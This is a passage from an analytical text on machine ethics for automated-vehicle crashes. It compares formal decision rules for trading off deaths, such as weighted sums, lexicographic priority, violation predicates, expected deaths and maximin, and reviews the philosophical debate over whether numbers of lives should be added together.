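Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, defines dominance for any two things made up of parts: one dominates the other when each of its parts is at least as good as the matching part of the other. In the crash case, swerving kills fewer adults, but going straight kills fewer children and fewer dogs, so dominance gives no verdict. It is the least controversial of the five rules because every weighted sum with positive weights agrees with its verdicts. But it gives few of them. It can't rank one dead child against a thousand dead adults, and it applies less often the more categories an author distinguishes. With a single category for humans and none for dogs, it would have favored swerving in the crash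 case.

"No verdict" is different from a tie. If two options are equally bad, making one slightly less bad breaks the tie. But if going straight kills two adults instead of three, dominance still gives no verdict, because swerving still kills fewer adults and more children.

The fifth rule uses a violation predicate, a true-or-false statement that an option breaks a principle. For the principle that no human should die, it is:

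V(x) = 1 if T(x) ≥ 1, and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The option with the smaller V is better.

Both options score 1, so they tie. They would also tie if there were three hundred pedestrians.

| Rule | Straight ahead | Swerve | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total human deaths | 3 | 2 | Swerve |
| Weighted sum (adult 1, child c, dog 0) | 3 | 1 + c | Straight if c > 2, tie if c = 2, swerve if c < 2 |
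| Children first, then adults | 0 children, 3 adults | 1 child, 1 adult | Straight |
| Dominance | 3 adults, 0 children, 0 dogs | 1 adult, 1 child, 2 dogs | No verdict |
| Predicate "a human dies" | True | True | Tie |

All five rules are transitive, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. People who judge one pair at a time can easily violate transitivity. Wei gives an example with the welfare of two people. The distribution (6, 6) seems better than (5, 9) because it is equal. Then (6, 7) seems better than (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses. But (5, 9) seems better than (6, 7) because neither is equal and (5, 9) has the higher total, so the three judgements form a cycle.

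A reasonable-looking compromise between rules can do the same. Suppose an author finds strict priority for children too extreme and writes: "Prefer the option that kills fewer children, unless it kills at least four more adults, in which case prefer the other option." Suppose also that a car can go left and kill two children, take the middle path and kill one child and three adults, or go right and kill six adults.

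1. The middle is better than left, because it kills one child fewer and only three more adults.
2. Right is better than the middle, for the same reason.
3. Left is better than right, because right kills six more adults.

No option is best. A program that compares the first two options on its list and then compares the winner with the third will always pick the third, so the order of the list decides who dies. Testing the rule only on crashes with two options won't reveal this fault. A weighted sum can't have it, because it gives each option a single number.

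### Large weights in place of a priority

The priority for children is easy to write in the typed language of the earlier specification. If `better` is a relation between two options, and `child_deaths` and `adult_deaths` give an integer for each option, the rule is:

```
tff(children_first, axiom,
    ! [X: option,Y: option] :
      ( better(X,Y)
    <=> ( $less(child_deaths(X),child_deaths(Y))
        | ( child_deaths(X) = child_deaths(Y)
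          & $less(adult_deaths(X),adult_deaths(Y)) ) ) ) ).
```

Many programs that choose between options need a single cost for each one, so an engineer may be tempted to imitate the priority with a large weight on children. This works as long as the number of adults has a limit. If a crash can kill at most three adults, a child weight of 4 gives exactly the same ranking as the axiom. An extra dead child adds at least 4 to the cost, and the adults can never make up more than 3 of that. In general, if N is the largest possible number of adult deaths and C(x) < C(y), then

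W(y) − W(x) = c·(C(y) − C(x)) + A(y) − A(x) ≥ c − N,

which is positive whenever c is greater than N.

Suppose the same program must choose between hitting five adults on one side of the road and one child on the other. The adults count for 5 and the child counts for 4, so the program steers at the child, the opposite of what the rule requires. It gives no warning, because the addition is correct and every number has the right type. With four adults, it would report a tie.

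A rule with more levels needs weights that multiply from one level to the next, just as a minute is 60 seconds and an hour is 3,600. If the rule puts children first, then adults, then dogs, and the car can meet at most three adults and two dogs, a dog can weigh 1, an adult 3 and a child 12, because three adults and two dogs together weigh 11. If the car might meet a fourth adult, the child's weight has to rise to 15, even though the order of priority is the same.

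No finite weight is large enough for crashes of every size, and an infinite weight doesn't work either. *Trolley Problem Notes* gives every action a cost of sacrifice, which for a utilitarian is the number of casualties and for a moral absolutist is +∞ if the action is unacceptable. An infinite cost suits an absolute prohibition, which rules out all forbidden actions equally. But if an author gives a child's death infinite cost to express a priority, one dead child costs as much as two, or as one child and ten adults. When every option kills a child, all the options tie, whereas the lexicographic rule would go on to compare the numbers.

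A very large finite weight can cause integer overflow. If each child's death has a weight of one billion, three deaths total three billion, which is more than a standard 32-bit signed integer can hold. On many machines the total then wraps round to a negative number, so killing three children is scored as a benefit. A proof about the formula might not expose this error, because TPTP's integers have no upper limit.

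An engineer who must use weights can write the limit into the specification as a condition, so that a crash with too many adults triggers an error instead of a wrong answer. Readers also need to know what the weight is for, because the number 4 doesn't show which view the author had. Some people think a child's death is four times as bad as an adult's, and on their view five adults should outweigh one child. A weight of 4 states that view correctly but misstates the view that children come first.

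### Rules that count broken principles

Two published systems rank actions by predicates that have the same truth value for three deaths as for three hundred.

In *Formal Raising*, Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump propose that AI developers write selected moral values as properties that a program can check, and use them both to train a system and to choose its actions. Each property has a priority, and some are strict rules. For each property i, a predicate vᵢ(a) is 1 if action a violates the property and 0 if it doesn't. For each priority level Π, the framework adds up the violations:

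V_Π(a) = the sum of vᵢ(a) over all properties i with priority Π.

It compares two actions at the highest level where these sums differ, and the action with the smaller sum is better. An action that violates a strict rule ranks below any action that doesn't. Apart from the strict rules, this is lexicographic priority applied to counts of broken principles instead of counts of people.

The example properties include protection of life at priority 100, avoiding serious harm at 90, respect for autonomy at 70, truthfulness at 50 and privacy at 40. The numbers only fix the order, so a property at 100 isn't twice as important as one at 50. In one scenario, an attacker asks for a person's location. A true answer endangers a life and a false one violates truthfulness, so the false answer is better at level 100. The ranking permits lying to save a life without a written exception, which is an advantage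 because exceptions are hard to list in advance. The program's explanation can still record that the lie broke a principle.

In the demonstration program, each action's description has a true-or-false field called `endanger_human_life`, which is true whether the action endangers one person or five. Both options in the crash case endanger someone, so they tie on protection of life. They also tie on serious harm, so the program reports that its ethical model is underdetermined. Drechsler and Plump want the program to report this because an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of certainty. They suggest that a higher layer could then ask a human, add properties or use some non-ethical objective.

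The consequences are worse when a less important principle breaks the tie. Suppose that a true answer leads the attacker to five people and a lie leads him to one. Both answers endanger human life and cause serious harm, so they tie at levels 100 and 90. They first differ at level 50, where the lie violates truthfulness, so the program picks the true answer. That choice endangers four more people to uphold a principle ranked well below protection of life.

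An author could repair this within the framework by replacing the single property with a series of properties, all at priority 100: "at least one human dies", "at least two humans die", and so on up to n. An option that kills T(x) people violates T(x) of these properties, or n if T(x) is larger than n. Going straight violates three and swerving violates two, so swerving is better. But the program now needs a number instead of a Boolean, and with twenty properties it can't distinguish twenty deaths from twenty-one. Drechsler and Plump describe their scheme as intentionally simple and mention quantitative risk as one possible extension.

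Counting principles also makes the ranking depend on how an author divides them up. Suppose she replaces "protect life" with "protect pedestrians", "protect passengers" and "protect children", all at priority 100. Going straight violates one of these and swerving violates two, so going straight ranks higher. If she then drops "protect children" because the other two already cover everyone in the crash, the options tie.

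The second system comes from work on uncrewed aircraft. Dennis and Fisher repeat its definitions from a 2016 paper that they wrote with Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster. An abstract ethical principle, Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. An ethical policy is a finite set of such principles in order of gravity, and principles may be equally grave. The notation runs the opposite way to what one might expect, because a "greater" principle is one that is less bad to violate. For an aircraft that has to make an emergency landing, the order is

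do not damage property > do not damage self > do not harm animals > do not harm people,

so harming people is the gravest violation.

Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, gives the method for ranking plans. In slightly expanded form, plan P1 is worse than plan P2 in any of these cases:

1. P1 violates an ethical concern and P2 violates none.
2. Among the concerns that only one of the plans violates, the worst that P1 violates is more serious than the worst that P2 violates.
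3. The worst concerns are equally bad, but P1 violates more concerns than P2 does.

None of this depends on how many people a plan harms. If we apply the aircraft's principles to the crash case, and both options do the same damage to the car and other property, then both violate "do not harm people", but swerving also violates "do not harm animals". The shared violation cancels out, so the car goes straight and kills three people instead of two because there were dogs in the car, and it would still go straight if there were three hundred pedestrians.

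This result is strange because the policy puts people above animals, as most people would want. The same ordering applied to casualty counts, with humans first and dogs second, favors swerving. The problem comes from replacing the number of people with a yes or no. This turns a difference in human deaths into a tie, so the ranking then depends on the dogs. *Formal Raising* would give the same strange result if someone added a low-priority property for animals.

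The two systems can also disagree. Suppose killing a pedestrian and killing a passenger violate different principles of equal gravity. One plan kills a pedestrian, damages the car and knocks down a fence. The other kills a passenger and a dog but damages nothing. By Dennis's third clause, the first plan is worse because it violates three principles and the second violates only two. Under Drechsler and Plump's rule, with the same principles in the same order, the plans tie at the top level, so the next level decides, and the second plan is worse because it kills the dog.

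These predicates do work well in the cases Dennis and her colleagues designed them for. The aircraft may be able to land in an empty field, on an empty road, in a field with power lines or in a field with people in it, and their model checking covered any combination of these plans. If the aircraft can avoid people altogether, it doesn't need to count them. In another scenario, an aircraft can turn left and damage itself and some airport hardware, turn right and risk hitting people, or continue and risk hitting a manned aircraft. It turns left, which seems correct. The number of people matters once every available plan harms someone, as in the crash case.

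### Scores built from a user's answers

A weighted sum needs weights, but most people couldn't say how many adults a child is worth. The scoring model in the Deathly Dilemma derives the weights from simpler questions. In TPTP's outline, a person rates each of the seven dimensions of a life, such as type, age or health, as important, somewhat important or not important. They then give each value within a dimension one of four ranks: "really want to save", "kinda want to save", "indifferent" or "willing to kill". Importance determines a multiplier, rank determines a score, and a formula combines them into the value of a group of lives.

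The outline leaves the numbers and the exact formula open. The obvious formula is a sum over every life i in the group and every dimension j:

value = Σᵢ Σⱼ mⱼ·sᵢⱼ,

where mⱼ is the multiplier for the dimension and sᵢⱼ is the score for that life's rank in it. For illustration, take multipliers of 2, 1 and 0, and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

Suppose a user thinks that type is important, age is somewhat important and nothing else matters. She really wants to save humans and children, somewhat wants to save adults and is indifferent to dogs. Age doesn't apply to dogs in her answers, so it scores 0 for them. An adult is then worth 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, a child 2·2 + 1·2 = 6 and a dog 0. The pedestrians are worth 15 in total and the group in the car 11, so the model predicts that she will swerve to save the pedestrians. This is the weighted sum again, with a child worth 1.2 adults.

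Now suppose that age is important to her, type is only somewhat important, and she is indifferent to adulthood. An adult is then worth 2 and a child 6, so the pedestrians are worth 6 and the group in the car 8. The model therefore predicts that she goes straight. A child counts as much as three adults, although she never said so and might not agree. The ratio depends on both her answers and the numbers that a designer attached to them.

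Those numbers matter even when the order of the ranks stays the same. A designer might number the ranks 3, 2, 1 and 0 to avoid negative scores. With the second set of answers, an adult is then worth 5 and a child 9, so the two humans in the car are worth 14, less than the pedestrians' 15. But "indifferent" now scores 1, so each dog is worth 1, and the car's total rises to 16. The model still predicts that she goes straight, but only because of two dogs she is indifferent to. If the designer applied the age dimension to animals, the additive formula would also give a puppy the same bonus for youth as a child.

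The model is meant to predict choices, and TPTP says the project's tasks include surveying people's rankings and scenario choices and testing the model's accuracy. Accurate predictions would show that the scores describe how people choose, but someone who wanted to use the scores in a car would still have to argue that people choose well.

### When deaths are only probable

So far every death has been certain. If each person has only some chance of dying, the ranking can change although nobody's values have. The usual extension of "fewest deaths" is fewest expected deaths. If pᵢ(x) is the chance that person i dies under option x, then

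expected deaths(x) = p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + pₙ(x).

Suppose each of the three pedestrians has a 0.6 chance of dying if the car goes straight, and each of the two people in the car has a 0.95 chance of dying if it swerves. The expected number of deaths is then 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for going straight and 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 for swerving, so the rule now favors going straight, although it favored swerving when the deaths were certain.

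Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, show how a car might estimate such risks. Their simulated car has to hit either two pedestrians or a rigid barrier. In one example it is travelling at 20 metres per second, brakes for about ten metres and hits its target at 17.32 metres per second. They estimate the danger to pedestrians from the speed of impact, and the danger to passengers from how far the front of the car crumples, treating anything under 0.59 metres as low risk. A cost function puts both dangers on one scale, giving everyone equal value, and the car steers towards the option with the lower cost.

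They cite British data on 108 pedestrian accidents, which give a fatality rate of 11 per cent for impacts at 50 to 60 kilometres per hour. At that rate, hitting three pedestrians would cause 0.33 expected deaths, and swerving would be better only if each person in the car had less than a 16.5 per cent chance of dying. The sample is small, and Pickering and Burnham hold age fixed although it affects survival. Still, at ordinary speeds an error in the estimated risk could easily matter more than an error in the number of people.

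Minimizing expected deaths is itself a moral choice, because it treats all ways of reaching the same average alike. If the deaths are independent, going straight has a 21.6 per cent chance of killing all three pedestrians, while swerving can kill at most two people. A designer who most wants to avoid a crash with three deaths would therefore swerve, even though going straight has fewer expected deaths. If the pedestrians are standing so close together that either all die or none do, the chance of three deaths rises to 60 per cent, but the expected number stays at 1.8.

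Lexicographic priority fares worse under uncertainty. A rule could compare expected child deaths first and consider adults only if these are equal, but probabilities from sensors will almost never be exactly equal. In practice, a rule meant to put children first would therefore almost always ignore adults. If the car estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a child is behind a parked van on one side, and half that chance on the other, the rule chooses the second side no matter how many adults are visible there.

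Violation predicates need a risk threshold, since almost anything a car does has some chance of killing someone. *Formal Raising* describes its property for protecting life as avoiding "substantial danger", so somebody must decide what is substantial. Wei argues that any such cut-off gives odd results. Suppose someone may intervene to help five people only if a sixth person's risk of death stays below 20 per cent.

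| | Five people's chance of survival | Sixth person's risk of death | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Rises from 10% to 20% | Rises from 0% to 19% | Yes |
| Second case | Rises from 1% to 99% | Rises from 19.9% to 20.01% | No |

The first intervention prevents 0.5 expected deaths among the five and adds 0.19 for the sixth person. The second prevents 4.9 and adds about 0.001, but the rule forbids the second. A defender of cut-offs could reply that the limit should apply only to the risk that the intervention adds, which resolves Wei's pair of cases. However, the revised rule also allows several interventions in a row, each adding 19 percentage points of risk to the same person, unless it takes earlier interventions into account.

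Fuzzy logic softens the jump at the cut-off. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses it to assess ethical risk, with a medical case as the example. A risk can belong to the category "high" to any degree between 0 and 1, so risks of 19.9 and 20.01 per cent would get nearly the same treatment. However, belonging to "high" to degree 0.7 isn't a 70 per cent chance of death, and adding up such degrees wouldn't give expected deaths. Choosing the curve that assigns the degrees is also a judgement about risk, just as choosing the cut-off was.

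The philosopher Derek Leben offers a rule that starts from individual risks and doesn't add them up. The car estimates everyone's chance of survival under each option, finds the lowest of these chances and picks the option where it is highest. If sᵢ(x) is person i's chance of survival under option x, the car maximizes

min(s₁(x), s₂(x), …, sₙ(x)).

Decision theorists call this maximin. With the risks above, the lowest chance of survival is 0.4 if the car goes straight and 0.05 if it swerves, so it goes straight. When the deaths are certain, the lowest chance is 0 either way and the options tie. A common extension, leximin, then compares the second-lowest chances, then the third-lowest, and so on. For the five humans, going straight gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and swerving gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Swerving has the higher third value, so leximin chooses it. When every death is certain, leximin gives the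 same result as the rule of fewest deaths.

Leben takes maximin from John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know what position in society they would occupy, and argued that they would protect the worst position. Applied to a crash, maximin reflects how risk is distributed, which expected deaths leave out. A 95 per cent risk of death for one person and a 5 per cent risk for each of nineteen people both come to 0.95 expected deaths, but maximin ranks the second higher, and many people would think it fairer because it spreads the risk.

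Keeling objects that the rule gives far too much weight to whoever is worst off. Suppose one option exposes a single person to a 95 per cent risk of death, and the other exposes a thousand people to a 94 per cent risk each. The lowest chance of survival is 5 per cent under the first option and 6 per cent under the second, so maximin picks the second. The result is 940 expected deaths instead of 0.95, and maximin would pick the same option however many people faced the 94 per cent risk. Leximin makes the same choice, because there is no tie to break.

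The objection seems decisive against the rule as it stands. Even self-interested people would reject this result if they thought they were equally likely to be any of the 1,001 people. The first option would give each of them about a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, and the second about 94 per cent. Rawls doesn't let his choosers use such probabilities, but that restriction is hard to justify when the car has just counted the people. The rule also makes a thousand lives depend on a difference of one percentage point, which is probably smaller than the error in the car's estimates.

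A natural repair is to treat chances of survival within five points of each other as equal, and then pick the option with fewer expected deaths. This gives the right answer in Keeling's case, but it can rank options in a circle, as the compromise about children and adults does. Suppose the lowest chances of survival in three options are 5, 9 and 13 per cent, and the expected deaths are one, two and three. The first option beats the second and the second beats the third, because each gap is only four points and the expected deaths decide. The third beats the first, because the gap between them is eight points and the higher chance of survival decides.

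## Whether lives may be added together

A rule that ranks three deaths as worse than two is based on the assumption that more deaths are worse than fewer. Most people find this too obvious to need a defense, but Taurek (1977) denies it in *Should the Numbers Count?*. He imagines six people who will die without a drug that someone else owns. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people think the owner ought to save the five, unless there is a special reason to save David. Taurek thinks the owner may save either David or the five, and that the numbers alone are no reason to choose the five.

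### The case against counting

One of his arguments starts from what David could do if the drug were his own.

1. David would do nothing wrong by taking his own drug and letting five strangers die.
2. If David may choose the outcome that is best for him, anyone without special obligations to the five may choose that outcome on his behalf.
3. So nobody has a duty to save the five merely because there are more of them.

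Most people think that someone may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life. Together with the second premise, this implies that a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life. Taurek accepts this surprising conclusion.

Taurek also argues from friendship. If the owner knows and likes David, it seems permissible to save him. But liking someone is a weak excuse for neglecting a real duty. If the owner had signed a contract to deliver the drug to the five, his fondness for David wouldn't release him from it. Without a contract, fondness is enough to permit saving David, so Taurek concludes that the owner has no duty to the five.

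Taurek's deepest argument challenges the claim that five deaths are worse than one. He asks for whom they are worse. Each of the five would lose his life, David would lose his, and nobody would lose five lives. Taurek would save five objects from a fire rather than a sixth, equally valuable one in another room, because the five together are worth more to him. But a person's death matters to him because of what that person loses, and David would lose no less by being alone.

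Taurek would toss a coin because he sees no reason to favor either side, and the toss gives each of the six people an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, thinks that on this view the owner must save one group but may save either, and is not morally required to toss a coin.

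Taurek allows counting in one kind of case, which may include rules for cars. In Taurek's example, a volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a few at the south, and a Coast Guard captain has the only ship. The captain may well have a duty to go north, but Taurek traces it to a policy that the islanders could have agreed on when they paid for the ship. If none of them knew where they would be during an eruption, saving the larger group would give each of them the best chance of survival. In the crash case, someone equally likely to be any of the five humans has a 60 per cent chance of surviving if the car spares the larger group, and a 50 per cent chance if it tosses a coin. A manufacturer also sets its rule in advance, so it could count deaths without claiming that three deaths are worse than two.

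The agreement is fair only if people don't know which group they will be in. Islanders who already live in the south know that the policy favors the north. Similarly, someone who usually drives alone could object to a rule that always spares the larger group.

### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, breaks the arguments down into claims that can't all be true and asks which one to give up. The case of the arm produces three:

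- If it costs us nothing either way, we ought to save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm.
- We needn't save a stranger's life at the cost of our own arm.
- Whether we ought to save the life can't depend on whose arm it is.

Taurek gives up the first claim. Parfit thinks nearly everyone should give up the third, because the permission to save an arm is agent-relative, meaning that each person may give some priority to *himself*. David may keep his own drug, but this doesn't show that a bystander may give David the drug. The permission does extend to an owner who loves David, since David's death would be a terrible loss to the owner. If the owner merely prefers David, most people would conclude that he ought to save the five. These replies seem right, and they leave only the argument that losses don't add up.

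Taurek points out that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. Parfit agrees, but says that people who add up suffering never thought otherwise. He argues that someone can sensibly judge that fifty headaches in his own life would be worse than one migraine, because he would suffer more, and that "more suffering" means the same thing if the fifty headaches belong to fifty people.

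This shows that the sum makes sense, but not that it matters morally. Parfit's main argument that it does matter is that denying it is incredible, because the denial implies that a million people's suffering is no worse than one person's. This argument doesn't refute someone who accepts that implication, though few people will want to accept it.

Parfit sees some value in giving David a chance, but thinks five lives outweigh it. Tossing a coin to decide between saving one person's life and another's arm would also give the second person a chance, but the life matters more. He argues that saving the larger group does show equal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a compromise in which the numbers count, but the value of tossing a coin may outweigh a small difference, such as 1,000,000 people against 1,000,001.

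### Breaking a tie instead of adding

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue that a rescuer must save the larger group, but they try to show this without adding up anyone's losses. Doggett explains their argument with an example in which Alan needs the whole supply of a medicine, while Bob and Christine need half each.

1. If only Alan is in danger, the rescuer must save him.
2. If Bob is also in danger, his claim balances Alan's, and the rescuer may save either.
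3. If Christine joins Bob and the rescuer may still save either side, her presence has made no difference, although her life matters as much as theirs.
4. Her claim should therefore break the tie, and the rescuer must save Bob and Christine.

In the crash case, Ann balances Dee and Bea balances Eve. Cass has nobody to balance her, so the car should swerve.

Doggett denies that Taurek's view ignores Christine. On that view, the rescuer may save her, and must do so if he saves Bob. Also, if a fourth person, Diane, joined Bob and Christine, Kamm and Scanlon would still tell the rescuer to save the same group as before. Diane would change only who gets into the boat, just as Christine does on Taurek's view.

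The more common objection is that tie-breaking is a form of addition. Christine's claim is no stronger than Alan's and wins only because Bob's claim is on the same side, so Alan loses to two claims taken together. Kamm and Scanlon can reply that nobody compares Alan's loss with a combined loss. But Bob's claim has to keep balancing Alan's while Christine's breaks the tie, and it is hard to see how this differs from combining them. Otsuka rejects their claim to have avoided aggregation in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, and Kamm (2005) re-examines balancing and tie-breaking in light of his criticism in *Aggregation and two moral methods*. Zhang (2024) writes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that the tie-breaking argument has not persuaded its critics.

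The dispute makes no practical difference when a specification has two options and equal harms, because cancelling people in pairs always gives the same result as comparing totals. A prover could therefore show that the two rules are equivalent in this case. The rules can differ when harms are unequal, because a death doesn't cancel against a broken leg.

Otsuka gives a case in which comparing claims one by one, without ever adding them, goes wrong. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. Each of the first three patients would regain the use of two limbs from one pill and gain nothing from more. The fourth would regain the use of one limb with each pill.

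| Option | First three patients | Fourth patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each regains two limbs | Regains none |
| 2 | Two of them regain two limbs each | Regains one |
| 3 | One of them regains two limbs | Regains two |
| 4 | None of them regains any | Regains three |

Option 1 beats option 2 because the one pill they allocate differently restores two limbs to one person under option 1, but only one limb to another person under option 2. Option 2 beats option 3, and option 3 beats option 4, for the same reason. But option 4 beats option 1 because the fourth patient could gain three limbs and nobody else could gain more than two, so every option is worse than some other. A doctor who adds up the restored limbs avoids this cycle, since option 1 restores six and option 4 restores three.

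Scanlon may face the same circle. Otsuka notes that Scanlon is tempted to say that we shouldn't save a larger number of people from a serious harm if one person faces a significantly worse one. In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen (2014) rejects Otsuka's argument for inconsistency but offers a similar one against Taurek's own position.

### When small harms don't add up

Unrestricted addition also has consequences that most people reject. The philosopher Véronique Munoz-Dardé quotes a case from Scanlon in which Jones is receiving extremely painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. Freeing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and waiting would leave him in pain for an hour. Most people would free him even if a hundred million viewers were watching.

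*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) defends adding up some claims but not others. Preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving a life, but preventing any number of mild headaches cannot. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker adds up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and satisfies those with the largest total.

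The test of relevance is whether someone could permissibly put her own claim ahead of a stranger's strongest competing claim. She may use her own resources to save herself from paraplegia even if a stranger dies as a result, but not to save herself from a headache. This test uses the same permission that Parfit used to answer Taurek, but to determine whose claims count.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 63.9 per cent gave both answers his view requires. Another 31.2 per cent put the life ahead of any number of cases of either ailment, and 4.1 per cent said enough cases of either ailment could outweigh it. The respondents were mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and he warns that they aren't representative.

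### A choice that depends on a third option

Suppose a rescuer can save one person from death, a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger. Suppose also that losing a finger is relevant next to paraplegia but not next to death. Voorhoeve grants his critics the following comparisons:

1. Between the fingers and the paraplegias, the rescuer should save the fingers.
2. Between the paraplegias and the death, he should prevent the paraplegias.
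3. Between the death and the fingers, he should prevent the death.

When all three options are available, a life is at stake, so the fingers become irrelevant and the rescuer should prevent the paraplegias. If he can no longer save that one person's life, he should save the fingers instead. His choice between fingers and paraplegias therefore depends on an option he wouldn't take in either case.

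The relation `better(X,Y)` from the earlier specification can't express this, because it ranks two options without regard to what else is available. An author who agrees with Voorhoeve has to list the available options and work out the relevant claims from the whole list before comparing options. The three comparisons above form a circle, so a program that works through the list in pairs would again choose whichever option comes last. Deleting an option because the program never picks it is also dangerous. Without the option of saving the one life, the program will switch from preventing paraplegias to saving fingers.

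Refusing to add lives together doesn't remove this dependence. Otsuka imagines a drug that can save any one of A, B and C, and then a herb that makes it strong enough to save any two. Even someone who thinks numbers don't count should now save two people instead of A alone, because saving A and B is better for B and worse for nobody. Saving B and C would also be acceptable. But if she can no longer save A together with anyone else, she may again save A alone.

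Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality has the same structure, and adapts an example from Kamm. A woman with a spare room may choose to live alone rather than take in an asylum seeker. Then an acquaintance whose hospitality she has promised to return asks to stay. She may not refuse him for the sake of her privacy, but she may give the room to the asylum seeker instead. The promise rules out living alone even though she doesn't end up keeping it. In the same way, Voorhoeve argues, respect for the person facing death rules out saving fingers. The example shows that the dependence needn't be irrational, but a billion people would still lose a finger out of respect for someone who dies anyway.

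### Conditions that lead to a sum

Someone can reach the rule of fewest deaths without adding anything. Consider three conditions on ranking outcomes:

- **Anonymity.** If two outcomes differ only in which people receive which fates, they are equally good.
- **More lives saved is better.** If one outcome saves everyone whom another saves, and somebody else as well, it is better.
- **Unaffected people don't matter.** People who fare the same under both outcomes make no difference to the comparison.

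The first two settle the crash case if the dogs are left out. By anonymity, killing Dee and Eve is exactly as bad as killing Ann and Bea. Killing Ann and Bea is less bad than killing Ann, Bea and Cass, so swerving is less bad than going straight. The same steps work for any two death tolls if the ranking is transitive and doesn't depend on which options are available.

Taurek would have to reject anonymity to block this proof. He can say that a rescuer may save either of two equal groups, but not that their deaths are equally bad in themselves, because an extra death on one side would then make that side worse. Anonymity also rules out special concern for friends and any priority for Eve because she is a child. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) shows that anonymity conflicts with comparing people's claims in pairs. Suppose Tom, Dick and Harriet have welfare levels of (1, 2, 3) in one outcome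 and (3, 1, 2) in another. Anonymity makes the outcomes equally good. But Tom gains two units from the change while Dick and Harriet lose one each, so the largest individual claim favors the second outcome. A further change to (2, 3, 1) gives Dick the largest claim, and a change back to (1, 2, 3) gives it to Harriet, so the comparisons form a cycle.

Requiring a rule to prefer the option that saves more lives excludes violation predicates, and also plain maximin when the deaths are certain. Both can rank two options as equal even when one saves more people.

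When all the harms are equal deaths, the condition about unaffected people follows from the other two. It matters more when harms or risks vary. Suppose Gus will die whatever the car does. The lowest chance of survival is zero under every option, so maximin ranks all the options equally, however differently everyone else fares. The condition rules out treating the options as equal for this reason.

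Even together, the three conditions don't force a sum when harms vary, because leximin satisfies them all. A further condition, continuity, excludes leximin by requiring that very small changes in people's harms never reverse a clear preference. With at least three people, a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies all these conditions must minimize

f(h₁) + f(h₂) + … + f(hₙ),

where hᵢ is the harm to person i and f gives greater harms greater weight. The function can make a death count a million times as much as a headache. But if the same function applies to crowds of every size, some number of headaches will outweigh a death.

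### Impossibility theorems and exact objectives

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't use exact objective functions, which give a definite ranking of every pair of outcomes. He draws on a theorem by Gustaf Arrhenius in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and well-being. The theorem shows that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. The best known is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

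The theorem doesn't rule out an exact ranking in the crash case. Four of the six conclusions involve creating or adding people, or comparing populations of different sizes, but the same five humans and two dogs exist whichever way the car goes. The other two can arise in a population of fixed size. One is that a population with less happiness, less equally distributed, can be better, and the other is that a population can be better although everyone in it is worse off. Counting human deaths avoids both, since an outcome with more deaths never ranks higher. The theorem would matter if the rule also counted the children Eve might have, because the two options would then lead to populations of different sizes.

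Eckersley thinks that driverless-car dilemmas get too much attention, and is more concerned with weapons, medical resources and risk scores in criminal justice. He expects similar conflicts between almost any competing objectives. Otsuka's pills example supports this expectation better than population ethics does, because the four patients are the same throughout. Otsuka also describes circular preferences that can arise for people who do add together harms to different people. The first of 26 buttons spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain, and each later button spares twice as many people a slightly milder pain, until the last spares about 34 million people the mildest pain. Many would prefer each button to the one before it, but also prefer the first to the last. A crash rule that weighs injuries as well as deaths could produce either kind of circular preference.

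One of Eckersley's remedies is a partial ordering, which can leave two outcomes unranked. He proves that leaving only one pair in a circle unranked is never enough. In the example of the death, the paraplegias and the fingers, suppose an author leaves only the death and the fingers unranked. The fingers still outrank the paraplegias, and the paraplegias outrank the death, so by transitivity the fingers outrank the death. The author wanted to avoid that result, so she has to leave a second pair unranked.

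His other remedy gives each comparison a probability, such as 70 per cent confidence that one outcome is better. Any consistent ranking must reject at least one judgement in a circle of m judgements, so the judgements' probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities is 1/m or more. With the fingers, the system must give at least one of the three judgements at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong. With the 26 buttons, it can spread the doubt so that no judgement has more than about a 4 per cent chance of being wrong.

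A system that is unsure still has to act. Eckersley suggests it could choose the action most likely to be best if it leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask a human. He also lists doing nothing, choosing at random and searching for a better option. A car with failed brakes has no time to ask a human and no third option to find. If it does nothing, it goes straight and kills three people.

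## Which categories a rule may mention

A driver whose brakes fail has a second or two to react, and nobody expects her to have worked out whose life matters more. But a programmer may have decided months or years in advance how an automated car will crash, as Goodall (2014) points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*. His formula for choosing a path adds up the severities of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. He considers severity the hardest part morally, and asks in one example whether it matters if the passengers on an oncoming bus are adults or children. Whoever writes the severity function has to decide this, because leaving age out treats it as irrelevant.

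### How a judgement becomes a declaration

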